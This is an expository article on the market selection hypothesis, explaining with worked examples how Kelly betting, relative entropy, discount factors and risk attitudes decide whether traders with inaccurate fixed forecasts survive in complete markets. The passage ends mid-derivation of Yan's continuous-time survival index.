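# Market selection and the survival of traders with inaccurate fixed beliefs

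## How betting moves wealth between traders who disagree

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competitive markets shift wealth from traders with inaccurate beliefs to traders with accurate ones. Two people who disagree about tomorrow's outcome can bet on it, and the loser pays the winner. If they keep betting and one of them has more accurate beliefs, that person should end up with nearly all the money. Economists have used this argument since the 1950s to defend the assumption that firms and investors act rationally and to explain why asset prices might reflect good forecasts.

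The market selection hypothesis applies most strongly to a trader who is wrong and never changes their mind. Such a trader may go broke, but the outcome depends on the size of the mistake, how much each trader saves, which bets the market offers and who else is betting.

### The argument from natural selection

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, wrote about firms rather than speculators. He argued that nobody can follow the instruction to "maximise profits" under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and these ranges overlap. One action may have a higher average profit but a wider spread than another, and it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. Instead, the economy selects firms by their results. Firms that realise positive profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to their actions. He imagined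 thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are those who chose that road by luck, though an observer might credit them with foresight.

Alchian argued that success is relative to actual competitors, not hypothetical perfect ones, so a trader with a poor forecast can prosper among traders with worse ones. He also warned against inferring skill from long survival, using an example from the mathematician Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early winner is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

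Milton Friedman made the best-known version of this argument in 1953. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reproduce the key passage, in which he argues that a business that happens to act as an informed maximiser of returns would prospers and gains the resources to expand, while one that does not loses resources and can survive only with outside money. Friedman took the same view of speculators. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, quote his claim that speculators can generally destabilise prices only if, on average, they buy high and sell low, and therefore lose money.

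Friedman's conclusion that surviving firms behave rationally is stronger than Alchian's, which is that the best of those present survive. Friedman's conclusion requires someone close to rational to be in the market to begin with, because selection works only on behaviour that is already present. As Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*, if no firm maximises profits, selection cannot favour a profit-maximising firm.

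Paul Cootner applied the idea to asset prices in 1964. He argued that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would increasingly influence the price and move it towards the true value. For a long time nobody tested this reasoning in a formal model. Blume and Easley, who began working on the question in 1981, coined the term "market selection hypothesis" for it.

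### A market made of bets

Much of the theory uses the same simple market, which Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) describe in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. In each round, exactly one of a finite list of states occurs. The true probabilities of the states are the same in every round, and earlier outcomes don't affect later ones. Before each round, the traders buy Arrow securities, each of which pays one unit if a named state occurs and nothing otherwise. The market is complete when traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible state.

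Traders in this market are price takers, meaning that each of them treats the prices as given and ignores the effect of their own orders. The model measures each trader's wealth as a share of the total, and supplies one unit of each security. The price of a security then has to equal the money that traders spend on it:

price of state *s* = sum over all traders of (wealth share × fraction of wealth bet on *s*)

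The prices add up to one, so they can be read as probabilities. If state *s* occurs, each trader's share changes as follows:

new wealth share = old wealth share × (fraction bet on *s* ÷ price of *s*)

A trader gains when they bet a larger fraction of their wealth on the state that occurred than the market as a whole did.

The usual benchmark for how traders choose their fractions is Kelly betting, in which a trader divides wealth across the outcomes in proportion to how probable the trader thinks each one is. This rule maximises the expected growth of the logarithm of wealth. If everyone follows it, the fractions in the first formula are the traders' forecasts, and the price is the average forecast weighted by wealth.

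The same result holds when traders bet on one side of an event instead of buying claims on every state at once. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves it for a market where traders whose forecast is above the price bet on the event, traders whose forecast is below it bet against, and the price settles where the two sides balance. Blume and Easley obtain the same price when traders also consume some of their wealth. If all traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, each consumes the same fraction of their wealth every round and bets the rest according to their beliefs, so wealth shares change just as they do above.

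### One round with two traders

Suppose Ada and Ben have 100 each. Ada gives an event a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.6. (Two people trading alone would each affect the price, so it is better to think of each as a crowd of small traders who share a forecast and take the price as given.) Ada puts 80 on the event and 20 against it. Ben puts 60 on it and 40 against. Of the 200 in the market, 140 backs the event, so a claim on it costs 0.70 and a claim against it costs 0.30.

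If the event occurs, those who bet on it split the 200 in proportion to their stakes, so Ada gets 80/140 of it and Ben gets 60/140. If the event does not occur, Ada gets 20/60 of the 200 and Ben gets 40/60.

| | Ada (forecast 0.8) | Ben (forecast 0.6) | Price of the event at these wealths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 100 | 100 | 0.700 |
| After the event occurs | 114.29 | 85.71 | 0.714 |
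| After the event fails | 66.67 | 133.33 | 0.667 |

Ada has in effect risked 33.33 to win 14.29, and Ben has taken the other side. If the true probability is 0.8, she gains 4.76 on average. If it is 0.6, Ben gains 4.76 on average, and if it is 0.7, neither can expect to gain. The result of one round is weak evidence of who is right, because even if Ada's forecast is exactly correct, she loses a third of her wealth one time in five.

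The last column shows that after the event occurs, Ada's forecast has more weight in the price, which moves towards it. Her new share, 4/7, equals the probability that an observer using Bayes' rule would assign to her forecast after one occurrence, having initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right. Blume and Easley conclude more generally that this market as a whole updates like a Bayesian learner, even though neither trader learns anything.

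Ada and Ben each hold a fixed forecast, a probability for the next outcome that stays the same whatever they have observed. A trader who learns revises that probability as outcomes come in, for instance by Bayes' rule. A committed prior is a probability distribution over whole histories. A trader adopts it once and uses it to choose a complete plan of action, which may still respond to observations. Fixed forecasts and committed priors are easily confused because both can be called "fixed beliefs". Blume and Easley show that any rule for revising forecasts corresponds to some single distribution over histories, so a trader can learn a great deal without ever abandoning a prior. A theorem about fixed forecasts does not automatically apply to such a trader.

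### Vanishing, surviving and dominating

A trader vanishes if their wealth share tends to zero as the number of rounds grows without end, survives if it does not, and dominates if it tends to one. Because these definitions describe only the limit, a trader who vanishes may still hold a large share for a long time.

Not everyone defines survival this way. Blume and Easley use the permissive version, under which a trader survives so long as their consumption does not tend to zero. It can fall very close to zero any number of times, provided it keeps recovering. They call a survivor negligible if the fraction of time the survivor's consumption spends above any given share of the total tends to zero. Easley and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a trader survives only if their wealth share eventually stays above some positive constant.

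The two definitions can give opposite answers. For example, two traders who bet on a fair coin and give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are equally wrong, in opposite directions. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1.5 and each tail divides it by 1.5, so the ratio has no long-run trend. With probability one, however, it rises above any level and falls below any positive level infinitely often, so each trader's share of total wealth keeps returning close to zero and close to one. Both traders therefore survive under the permissive definition, while under the strict one they neither survive nor vanish.

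### Why higher expected returns do not settle survival

The trader with the highest expected return does not necessarily win in the end. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.8 and its price stays at 0.7. A trader who stakes everything on the event every round has an expected return of about 14 per cent a round, against roughly 5 per cent for a Kelly bettor who knows the true probability. After twenty rounds, the first trader's expected wealth is about fourteen times what they started with, but their chance of having any money at all is about 1.2 per cent. The high average comes entirely from the rare cases in which they win every bet. Easley and colleagues state more generally that, in a market where every state has a positive probability, a trader who infinitely often puts nothing on some state vanishes.

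Something similar happens to firms that maximise the expected discounted value of the dividends they pay their owners. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner that this policy limits a firm's reserves, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts it.

All this bears on two papers that readers often take as refutations of Friedman. In the 1990 paper De Long and colleagues studied noise traders, people who trade on worthless information as if it were real. Their model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend. The price of one never changes. The price of the other depends on what the next generation of investors will pay for it, and some of those investors will be noise traders whose optimism varies at random. The second asset is therefore risky, but only because of the noise traders. Sophisticated investors, who judge the odds correctly, dislike the risk and hold back.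 That can push the price low enough to offer a premium to anyone willing to hold the asset, and noise traders who are optimistic on average hold a lot of it. De Long and colleagues derive the average gap between the two groups' returns:

noise traders' extra return = *ρ* − (1 + *r*)²(*ρ*² + *σ*²) ÷ (2*γμσ*²)

Here *ρ* is the noise traders' average over-optimism, *σ*² the variance of their errors, *r* the dividend, *γ* the investors' aversion to risk and *μ* the proportion of investors who are noise traders. The first term is the reward for holding more of the risky asset. The *ρ*² after the minus sign reflects the higher price optimists pay because their own buying raises it. The *σ*² beside it reflects bad timing, since noise traders buy most when other noise traders are buying too. Dividing by *σ*² reduces the penalty for over-optimism, because erratic opinions deter the investors who would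 otherwise exploit the mistake. Noise traders can earn more than the sophisticated investors only if they are moderately optimistic on average, and they earn less if they are pessimistic or extremely optimistic.

This is a real objection to Friedman's claim that mistaken speculators must lose money, but it doesn't show that they survive, as De Long and colleagues were careful to say. Noise traders' returns vary more, and a group with high expected wealth might still "be poor virtually for certain". The model's investors live for only two periods, so nobody builds or loses a fortune over the long run, and the basic model takes the proportion of noise traders as given. The paper adds a version in which newcomers imitate earlier investors. Noise trading need not die out if they copy whichever strategy earned more, but its influence shrinks if they copy whichever gave its users more utility.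 These results concern which strategies become popular, while the market selection hypothesis is about who ends up with the money.

The second paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991), makes a bolder claim about traders who misjudge how variable returns are. These traders take too much risk and consume more, yet the probability that they eventually hold a high share of total wealth can be close to one. Because this result concerns long-run wealth, the objection about averages does not apply. The model's weakness is that its noise traders have no effect on prices. Blume and Easley object that they are therefore not really trading with the rational investors. If mistaken traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and accurate traders might be able to profit from them.

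As Ada's share of the wealth grows, she offers better odds to anyone who knows she is wrong, an effect the 1991 model leaves out. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, so that Ben is right, but Ada owns 99 per cent of the wealth. The price is then 0.798, almost exactly her forecast. Ben nearly doubles his money if the event does not occur and loses a quarter of it if it does. When the two were equally rich, he gained a third if the event did not occur and lost a seventh if it did.

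## Why wealth flows to the fixed forecast closest to the truth

Ben gets better odds as Ada gets richer, but both face the same price, so it cancels when their wealth is compared. Each outcome therefore changes their relative wealth by a fixed factor. When the event fails to occur, Ben's wealth doubles relative to Ada's, because he staked 40 per cent of his money against it and she staked 20 per cent of hers. When it occurs, his wealth falls by a quarter relative to hers, because he staked 60 per cent on it and she staked 80.

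This makes it fairly easy to work out who wins in the long run. Easley and colleagues do so for traders who reinvest everything and never change their forecasts, and Bottazzi and Dindo (2013) take almost the same steps for such traders in *Selection in asset markets*.

### Why a trader would bet their beliefs

Kelly worked out his betting rule in 1956 for a gambler who faces fixed odds, and Breiman developed it in 1961. In a market the odds depend on what everyone bets, but the rule stays the same. Suppose a trader gives the event probability *f*, its price is *p*, and the trader bets a fraction *a* of their wealth on it and the rest against it. The trader then expects the logarithm of their wealth to change by

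*f* log(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *f*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*))

The trader can't change the terms that contain *p*. The remaining terms, *f* log *a* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *a*), are largest when *a* equals *f*. Someone who wants the fastest expected growth in log wealth therefore stakes a share of their wealth equal to the probability they assign to the event, whatever the price. If the price were 0.9, Ada would still stake 80 per cent of her wealth on the event. She would in effect be betting against it, because the market as a whole would be staking 90 per cent.

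### From one round to the long run

Suppose that the event occurs *K* times in *T* rounds. Multiplying the changes together gives

Ben's wealth ÷ Ada's wealth = starting ratio × (0.6/0.8)^*K* × (0.4/0.2)^(*T* − *K*)

Now take logarithms and divide by *T*. The contribution of the starting ratio shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by. By the law of large numbers, *K*/*T* tends to the true probability *q*. The average growth of the log ratio therefore tends to

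*q* log(0.6/0.8) + (1 − *q*) log(0.4/0.2)

This expression splits into one term for each trader. The relative entropy of a forecast *f* is

*I*(*f*) = *q* log(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*))

It measures the average log-likelihood that a trader loses per round by using *f* instead of the true probability, and it is zero only when *f* equals *q*. (With more than two states, the sum has one term for each.) In this notation the result is

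long-run growth of log(Ben's wealth ÷ Ada's wealth) = *I*(Ada's forecast) − *I*(Ben's forecast)

If *I*(Ada's forecast) is larger, Ben's wealth grows without limit relative to hers and she vanishes. The same comparison applies to any number of traders with fixed forecasts. If one forecast has a lower relative entropy than all the others, the trader who holds it ends up with all the wealth with probability one, and the price converges to that forecast. This holds for any initial distribution of wealth in which every trader starts with some. Easley and colleagues add that it also holds however the economy's total wealth rises and falls, provided the total stays within fixed bounds.

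### Two forecasts that miss by the same amount

If the true probability is 0.7, Ada's forecast of 0.8 and Ben's forecast of 0.6 are both wrong by 0.1. With natural logarithms, Ada's relative entropy is about 0.0282 a round and Ben's is about 0.0216, so Ben drives Ada out. If a third trader, Cleo, knows that the probability is 0.7, her relative entropy is zero and she drives out both of them.

The table shows how many times richer the more accurate trader becomes if both traders start with equal wealth and the event occurs in exactly 70 per cent of rounds.

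| | Growth of log ratio per round | Wealth ratio after 100 rounds | Wealth ratio after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (0.6) against Ada (0.8) | 0.0066 | 1.9 | 711 |
| Cleo (0.7) against Ben (0.6) | 0.0216 | 8.7 | 2.4 billion |
| Cleo (0.7) against Ada (0.8) | 0.0282 | 16.7 | 1.7 trillion |

In the first row, luck can still decide who is richer after 1,000 rounds. If the event occurs 710 times instead of 700, Ada ends up about 26 times richer than Ben. Starting from equal wealth, Ben has about a 54 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and about a 67 per cent chance after 1,000. If Ada began with 99 times Ben's wealth, he would need about 700 rounds of average luck to draw level.

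Ada does worse than Ben because the proportional error matters, and the same error is proportionally larger on a less likely outcome. She stakes 0.2 on an outcome with a probability of 0.3, only two-thirds of the right amount. Ben's shortfall is on the likelier outcome, where he stakes six-sevenths of the right amount. The asymmetry grows sharply as a forecast approaches certainty. A forecast of 0.99 costs its holder 0.78 a round, while 0.41, which is equally far from the truth on the other side, costs 0.17. In a two-state market, ordinary distance from the truth reliably ranks forecasts only when the true probability is one half, the value Bottazzi and Dindo use in all their examples.

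For these two traders the dividing line is a true probability of about 0.707. Above it Ada wins, and below it Ben does.

Ada keeps making bets that ruin her because she expects to gain on Ben at a rate of 0.092 a round, while he expects to gain on her at 0.105. Blume and Easley explain the general point in terms of infinite histories. Ada is certain that the event will occur in 80 per cent of rounds in the long run, so she gives up all her wealth in histories with any other frequency in exchange for more in histories with that one. Ben does the same with 60 per cent. The actual history has a frequency of 70 per cent, which both regard as impossible, and Cleo ends up with the wealth they gave up there.

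### Wealth shares as posterior probabilities

Ada's wealth share after one round matched the probability that Bayes' rule would give to her forecast, and the match holds in every later round. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight on each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed outcome, then divides by the total so that the weights add up to one. When traders bet their beliefs, their wealth shares update by the same formula. Initial shares are the prior, later shares are the posterior, and the price is the predictive probability, which is the probability a Bayesian would give to the next outcome after averaging over the hypotheses.

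For example, suppose Ada and Ben start with equal wealth and the event occurs in seven of the first ten rounds, in any order. Ben then holds 51.6 per cent of the wealth and the price is 0.697. A Bayesian who at first thought 0.8 and 0.6 equally likely to be right would now give 0.6 a probability of 51.6 per cent, and the event a probability of 0.697 in the next round.

Norman describes the same process in the language of evolutionary game theory. When utility is logarithmic, consumption shares follow the replicator dynamics, in which each type's share grows in proportion to its fitness relative to the average. Here a trader's fitness is the fraction they bet on what happened, and the average fitness is the price.

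The comparison with Bayes' rule also limits how much worse the market price can forecast than the best trader. The product of the prices of all the outcomes that occurred equals the average, weighted by initial wealth, of the probabilities that the traders' forecasts gave to that whole history. It is therefore at least as large as any one trader's probability times that trader's initial share of wealth. If two traders start with equal wealth, the market price's total log loss exceeds the better trader's by at most log 2, or about 0.69. This bound holds over any number of rounds and doesn't require a fixed true probability.

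But a Bayesian who considers only 0.8 and 0.6 can't end up believing in 0.7, and the market price can't settle there either. Blume and Easley say that selection here cannot make the market do better than its best-informed trader. In the example, selection makes the price worse. When Ada and Ben were equally rich, their errors cancelled and the price was exactly 0.7. As Ben gains nearly all the wealth, the price moves to 0.6 and stays there. The market selection hypothesis holds in this case because the more accurate trader wins, but the price was right only while the less accurate trader still had money.

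### When two wrong forecasts tie

If two forecasts have the same relative entropy, the log of the wealth ratio has no trend. As with the two traders who bet on a fair coin, each trader repeatedly comes close to owning everything and to owning nothing. When the true probability is 0.7, Ben's forecast of 0.6 has the same relative entropy as one of about 0.7886. If those are the two forecasts, the price wanders between them and never settles. It can stay near one of them for a very long time, because a random walk without a trend tends to spend most of any long period on one side of its starting point.

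With only two states, at most two different forecasts can tie, one on each side of the truth. Blume and Easley (2006) study ties among larger groups in *The Market Organism*, a draft they describe as very incomplete. With three states, the forecasts with a given relative entropy form a closed curve around the true probabilities, so any number of different forecasts can tie. The price always stays within the region between the traders' forecasts. If those forecasts all lie on one side of the curve, this region excludes the truth, and even the long-run average price is far from it.

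Blume and Easley also show that traders who tie do not always survive. Suppose there are more than three states and one trader's forecast, in log odds, lies strictly inside the region spanned by the other tied forecasts. Whichever states happen to occur more often, one of the others does better, and the trader in the middle vanishes. This can happen only if the traders save at different rates.

A small change in a forecast breaks an exact tie. If the forecast of 0.7886 moves to 0.788, its holder drives Ben out of the market, and if it moves to 0.789, Ben survives alone. Ties therefore explain little about why mistaken traders persist, unless something other than coincidence produces them.

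### Selection depends on what traders bet

In the derivation, beliefs matter only through the fractions of wealth that traders bet, so a betting rule can offset a wrong belief or undo the advantage of a correct one. Suppose Ada still thinks the probability is 0.8 but never bets more than 70 per cent of her wealth on one outcome. She now bets exactly as Cleo does and drives Ben out. A trader who knows that the probability is 0.7 but likes risk, and always bets 85 per cent on the event, loses to Ben.

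In *Evolution and market behavior*, Blume and Easley (1992) analysed selection over trading rules, including rules that no rational person would choose. They found that a trader ends up with all the wealth if their rule gives the highest expected growth of wealth share in all circumstances and nobody else uses it. When all traders save at the same rate, that rule is to bet in proportion to the true probabilities, as a trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs does. The market selection hypothesis therefore holds when such a trader is present. Without one, the more accurate trader need not win and the price can stay wrong. Blume and Easley later wrote that a rational trader can lose all their money to someone whose rule is inconsistent with rationality, even if both save the same amount.

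Bottazzi and Dindo construct examples with two traders and a true probability of 0.5. The first trader believes 0.25 and the second, who is more accurate, believes 0.65. If both have logarithmic utility, the second wins. In one example, however, the second trader is less risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies. When the price is 0.65, this trader still bets 65 per cent of their wealth on the event. When the price is 0.25, the event seems so underpriced to them that they bet about 91 per cent, which is further from 50 per cent than the first trader's 25. Whichever trader is richer therefore tends to get richer still. In the simulations the two start with equal wealth, and either can end up with all of it, depending on early luck.

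In another example, the second trader has logarithmic utility and the first is more cautious. The cautious trader bets 25 per cent on the event when the price is 0.25, but about 44 per cent when it is 0.65. Each trader is now closer to the correct bet when the other is rich, so neither vanishes and the price keeps fluctuating between their beliefs. Moving bets towards the price has allowed a very inaccurate trader to survive. An outside observer might conclude that the true probability was changing, even though it was constant.

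These examples also show that traders may have no overall ranking. Bottazzi and Dindo add a third trader, who has logarithmic utility and believes 0.3. This trader drives out the cautious one who believes 0.25, and the trader who believes 0.65 drives out the one who believes 0.3. Yet the trader who believes 0.65 cannot drive out the cautious one. This can't happen among people who always bet the same fractions, because relative entropy ranks them all in a single order.

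Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé looked for simple rules that win with more general assets than Arrow securities. In 2005, they and Amir studied traders who all reinvest the same fraction of their winnings and whose rules do not depend explicitly on prices. The winning rule divides wealth among assets according to each asset's expected share of the total payout. Suppose one asset pays 1 in both of two states, and another pays 3 in the first state and nothing in the second. The first asset provides a quarter of the payout in the first state and all of it in the second. If the probability of the first state is 0.7, the rule puts 47.5 per cent of wealth in the first asset and 52.5 per cent in the second.

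Blume and Easley report that a trader who uses this rule drives out everyone else, unless another trader ends up holding the market, that is, owning every asset in proportion to its total value. In a market of Arrow securities, the rule means betting in proportion to the true probabilities. Bottazzi and Dindo point out that with other assets, the rule generally differs from the choice that maximises the expected growth of log wealth, even though it wins against other fixed rules.

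*On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (Badulina, Shatilovich and Zhitlukhin, 2024) gives the most general guarantee for an accurate trader. In its model, traders can bet as much or as little of their wealth as they like. The paper proves that a trader who always bets according to the true probabilities keeps a wealth share above some positive level, whatever strategies the others use. If this trader also regularly bets at least some minimum fraction of their wealth, the price converges to the truth.

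Part of the proof is simple for a trader who bets everything each round. Whenever the price is wrong, this trader's log wealth share grows on average by the relative entropy of the price. The share can never exceed one, which limits its total growth. If the trader starts with 1 per cent of the wealth, the relative entropies of the price over the whole future of the market add up to at most log 100 (about 4.6) on average.

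Badulina and colleagues also show that a trader who always bets at least some minimum fraction has this guarantee against all opponents only if the squared errors in the trader's own forecasts have a finite sum. A fixed forecast that is even slightly wrong fails this condition because it repeats the same error in every round, but a trader who learns fast enough can meet it.

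## How patience and accuracy jointly decide survival in complete markets

In each model so far, all traders saved the same fraction of their wealth, so nobody could get ahead by saving more. Investors normally choose how much to save, and a trader with a poor forecast may outlast an accurate one by saving much more.

Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that traders who predict accurately need not drive out the rest when everyone follows the same savings rule. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. These last two results follow from a condition that any two traders satisfy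 once they have finished trading.

### The condition for an efficient allocation

Each trader lives forever and receives some of a single consumption good in every round. A trader's discount factor *β*, a number between zero and one, is the weight they give to next round's utility relative to this round's, so utility *t* rounds ahead has weight *β*^*t*. Each trader uses their own probabilities to maximise expected discounted utility.

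Suppose that before the first round Ada can buy a unit of consumption for delivery in round *t*, on condition that one particular history has occurred by then. (Trading Arrow securities round by round leads to the same result.) The claim is worth *β*^*t* to her, times the probability she gives to that history, times her marginal utility, which is the extra utility she would get from one more unit. She adjusts her purchases until the worth of every such claim is proportional to its price. Cleo faces the same prices and does the same, so the prices cancel when their conditions are divided:

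Ada's marginal utility ÷ Cleo's marginal utility = constant × (*β* of Cleo ÷ *β* of Ada)^*t* × (Cleo's probability of the history ÷ Ada's probability of the history)

The constant depends on the traders' initial wealth. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises, so Ada consumes little if she is impatient or if she thought what happened was unlikely.

Blume and Easley derive this equation without using prices. It is the condition for a Pareto-optimal allocation, one in which nobody can gain, judged by their own beliefs, unless somebody else loses. Competitive trading in a complete market leads to such an allocation. The results therefore apply to complete markets and to any other arrangement that produces a Pareto-optimal allocation.

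### The survival index

Now take logarithms and divide by *t*. The constant fades away, and the average log ratio of the probabilities tends to the difference between the two relative entropies, as it did for traders who reinvested everything. This leaves

long-run growth of log(Ada's marginal utility ÷ Cleo's) = (log *β* of Cleo − *I*(Cleo's forecast)) − (log *β* of Ada − *I*(Ada's forecast))

Each bracket describes only one trader. Blume and Easley call it the trader's survival index:

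survival index = log *β* − *I*(forecast)

If Ada's index is lower than Cleo's, the ratio of Ada's marginal utility to Cleo's grows without limit. Cleo can't consume more than the economy's total, so her marginal utility can't fall to zero. Ada's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, so her consumption tends to zero. In a larger group, every trader without the highest index vanishes.

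The table gives an example in which the true probability is 0.7.

| | Forecast | Discount factor | Log discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.8 | 0.98 | −0.0202 | 0.0282 | −0.0484 |
| Cleo | 0.7 | 0.95 | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.97 | −0.0305 | 0.0216 | −0.0521 |

Ada has the least accurate forecast and wins. Cleo knows the true probability and vanishes.

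### How much error patience can cover

Ada outlasts Cleo if her discount factor is above 0.95 × *e*^0.0282, or about 0.977. The reason is easiest to see with logarithmic utility, when each trader spends a fraction 1 − *β* of their wealth every round. If Cleo spends 5 per cent and Ada 2 per cent, Ada gains about 3.1 per cent a round on Cleo by saving more and loses about 2.8 per cent a round by betting badly. Her wealth relative to Cleo's therefore doubles only about every 240 rounds.

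As Ada takes over, the price converges to 0.8, even though one of the original traders knew that the probability was 0.7. Blume and Easley prove that prices converge to the forecast of the trader with the highest index, provided that total consumption is the same in every state. (If it varied, scarcity would raise the price of claims on states with less consumption.) When traders differ in patience, prices therefore need not move towards the most accurate forecast in the market.

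Patience can't make up for every mistake, because a discount factor is always below one. Against a correct trader with a discount factor of 0.95, even an almost perfectly patient trader needs a forecast between about 0.543 and 0.830 to survive. If the correct trader's factor is 0.99, the range narrows to 0.633 to 0.762, and Ada and Ben would both vanish however patient they were.

These discount factors apply to one round, so the length of a round matters. Suppose 0.977 and 0.95 are the traders' yearly factors and they bet on 250 independent outcomes a year. The difference in patience is then spread over 250 bets, but Ada still loses as much on each bet as before. The more patient trader could survive with a forecast error of only about 0.007. Differences in patience therefore protect mistaken traders mainly in markets where traders bet infrequently on outcomes they disagree about.

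Cleo vanishes because she wants to consume early and sells her later consumption to pay for it, not because anyone has outwitted her. The same would happen if she and Ada had identical beliefs. By her own standards, ending up poor does not make her worse off.

### Why traders sell the consumption that would save them

When Ada and Cleo are equally patient, the earlier explanation about infinite histories also applies to consumption. Each is certain of a different long-run frequency. In a complete market, as Blume and Easley point out, each therefore sells everything they were due to consume in the histories that only the other thinks possible. Ada considers the actual history impossible, so she has sold in advance everything she would have consumed in the long run.

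Ada can still survive if she is patient enough, because this account concerns only whole infinite histories. In any particular round, she thinks the history so far is possible, but less likely than Cleo does. Her probability for it falls relative to Cleo's by about 2.8 per cent a round on average. With discount factors of 0.98 for Ada and 0.95 for Cleo, the weight Ada puts on consumption *t* rounds ahead rises relative to Cleo's by about 3.1 per cent for each extra round. This increase more than offsets the fall in her relative probability, so she buys a growing share of consumption in histories of a kind that she is sure will not continue forever.

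### What the theorems assume

Sandroni studied a Lucas tree economy, in which assets are like fruit trees and their fruit is all there is to consume. He proved that if traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only traders with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem covers any efficient allocation in an economy that meets a few conditions.

Total consumption must stay between two fixed positive amounts. The derivation above used the upper limit, and the result can fail if the total grows or shrinks too fast. Every trader's marginal utility must fall as consumption rises and increase without limit as consumption approaches zero, so that nobody chooses to consume nothing in a history they think possible. Traders must also give positive probability to everything that can happen. Blume and Easley assume this only for convenience, because a trader who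 ruled out something that later occurred would not survive anyway.

The market must also be complete. If some claims are missing, accurate traders may be unable to bet against a mistake, or may choose to save less than the traders who make it.

The theorem does not require the true probabilities to stay the same from round to round. It rests on comparing the probabilities that traders gave to the whole history, and a fixed forecast can do badly in that comparison even if it is right on average. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8 after a round in which it occurred and about 0.467 after a round in which it did not. It then occurs in 70 per cent of rounds in the long run, the same frequency as before. For such processes, Blume and Easley average the relative entropy over the situations in which the forecast is used. The average for Cleo's forecast of 0.7 is about 0.053 a round, nearly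 twice the relative entropy of Ada's forecast in the earlier example. An equally patient trader who knows the pattern drives Cleo out.

Theorem 8 of the 2006 paper, which gives a condition for a trader to vanish when traders learn and differ in patience, is wrong. Massari (2013) gives a counterexample in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* The derivation above concerns fixed forecasts and doesn't rely on that theorem.

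### Why risk attitudes drop out

Utility functions appear only on the left-hand side of the efficiency condition. Discount factors and probabilities fix the right-hand side, and so determine whether Ada's marginal utility grows without limit relative to Cleo's. Ada's attitude to risk affects how much she consumes at a given marginal utility, but if her marginal utility becomes infinite, her consumption goes to zero whatever her utility function is.

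This appears to contradict the examples of Bottazzi and Dindo, where risk attitudes decided who won. In those examples all traders save at the same rate. The bold trader who gave the event a probability of 0.65 bet 91 per cent of their wealth on it at a price of 0.25. After one occurrence and one non-occurrence, they had about 43 per cent of their starting wealth.

Now suppose that both traders choose how much to save, are equally patient, and total consumption is constant. The rival, who believes 0.25 and has logarithmic utility, still owns nearly everything, so the price is still close to 0.25. According to the efficiency condition, the bold trader's consumption is multiplied by 6.76 if the event occurs and by 0.218 if it does not, so one occurrence and one non-occurrence together raise it by 47 per cent. The bold trader bets as recklessly as before, but thinks a bet on the event is a bargain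 and cuts current spending to invest more. A cautious trader who sees a bargain spends more now because they expect to be rich later. This extra spending removes the advantage that cautious betting gave the trader who believed 0.25 in the other example.

Borovička (2011), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, explains why the effects offset each other. The usual power utility function has one parameter, the coefficient of relative risk aversion *γ*. Marginal utility is consumption to the power −*γ*, and logarithmic utility is the case *γ* = 1. This parameter determines both how willing people are to gamble and how willing they are to postpone consumption. Borovička shows that mistaken traders can survive if separate parameters determine the two.

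Even when risk attitudes don't affect who survives, they affect how quickly the others disappear. With power utility and bounded total consumption, a losing trader's consumption shrinks at a rate equal to the gap between the highest index and their own, divided by their *γ*. Suppose one loser's index is 0.02 below the winner's and their *γ* is 1, while another's index is 0.03 below and their *γ* is 3. The first loser's consumption shrinks by about 2 per cent a round and the second's by about 1 per cent, so the second's consumption grows without limit relative to the first's, despite the second's worse index. Without the winner, the first would survive and the second would die out. Cvitanic and Malamud (2010) found this kind of reversal in *Relative Extinction of Heterogeneous Agents*, showing that adding a third trader can change which of the other two dies out relative to the other.

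### Yan's index for a growing economy

If total consumption grows forever, the winner's marginal utility can fall towards zero, and the argument that removed risk attitudes no longer works. Blume and Easley show what happens with power utility and steady growth. The index becomes

log *β* − *I*(forecast) − *γ* × (growth rate of log total consumption)

People in a growing economy expect to be richer later. Someone with a high *γ* gets little extra utility from consumption when they are already rich, so they prefer to spend more now and let their share of the total decline. At 2 per cent growth a round, for example, having a *γ* of 1 instead of 3 gives a trader an advantage of about 0.040 a round. That is larger than the disadvantage from Ada's error, so with the lower *γ* she could drive out an equally patient Cleo. Blume and Easley add that *γ* would matter in the same way if the future were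 certain. They therefore attribute the effect to willingness to shift consumption between dates, and think it misleading to call it an effect of risk aversion.

Yan worked out the index for a continuously growing economy in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008). Total consumption grows at an average rate *μ* with volatility *σ*, and some investors are wrong about *μ*. Let *ρ* be the rate at which an investor discounts future utility, which is −log *β* when time is measured in rounds, and let *d* be the error in the investor's estimate of *μ*. Repeating the derivation in continuous time gives

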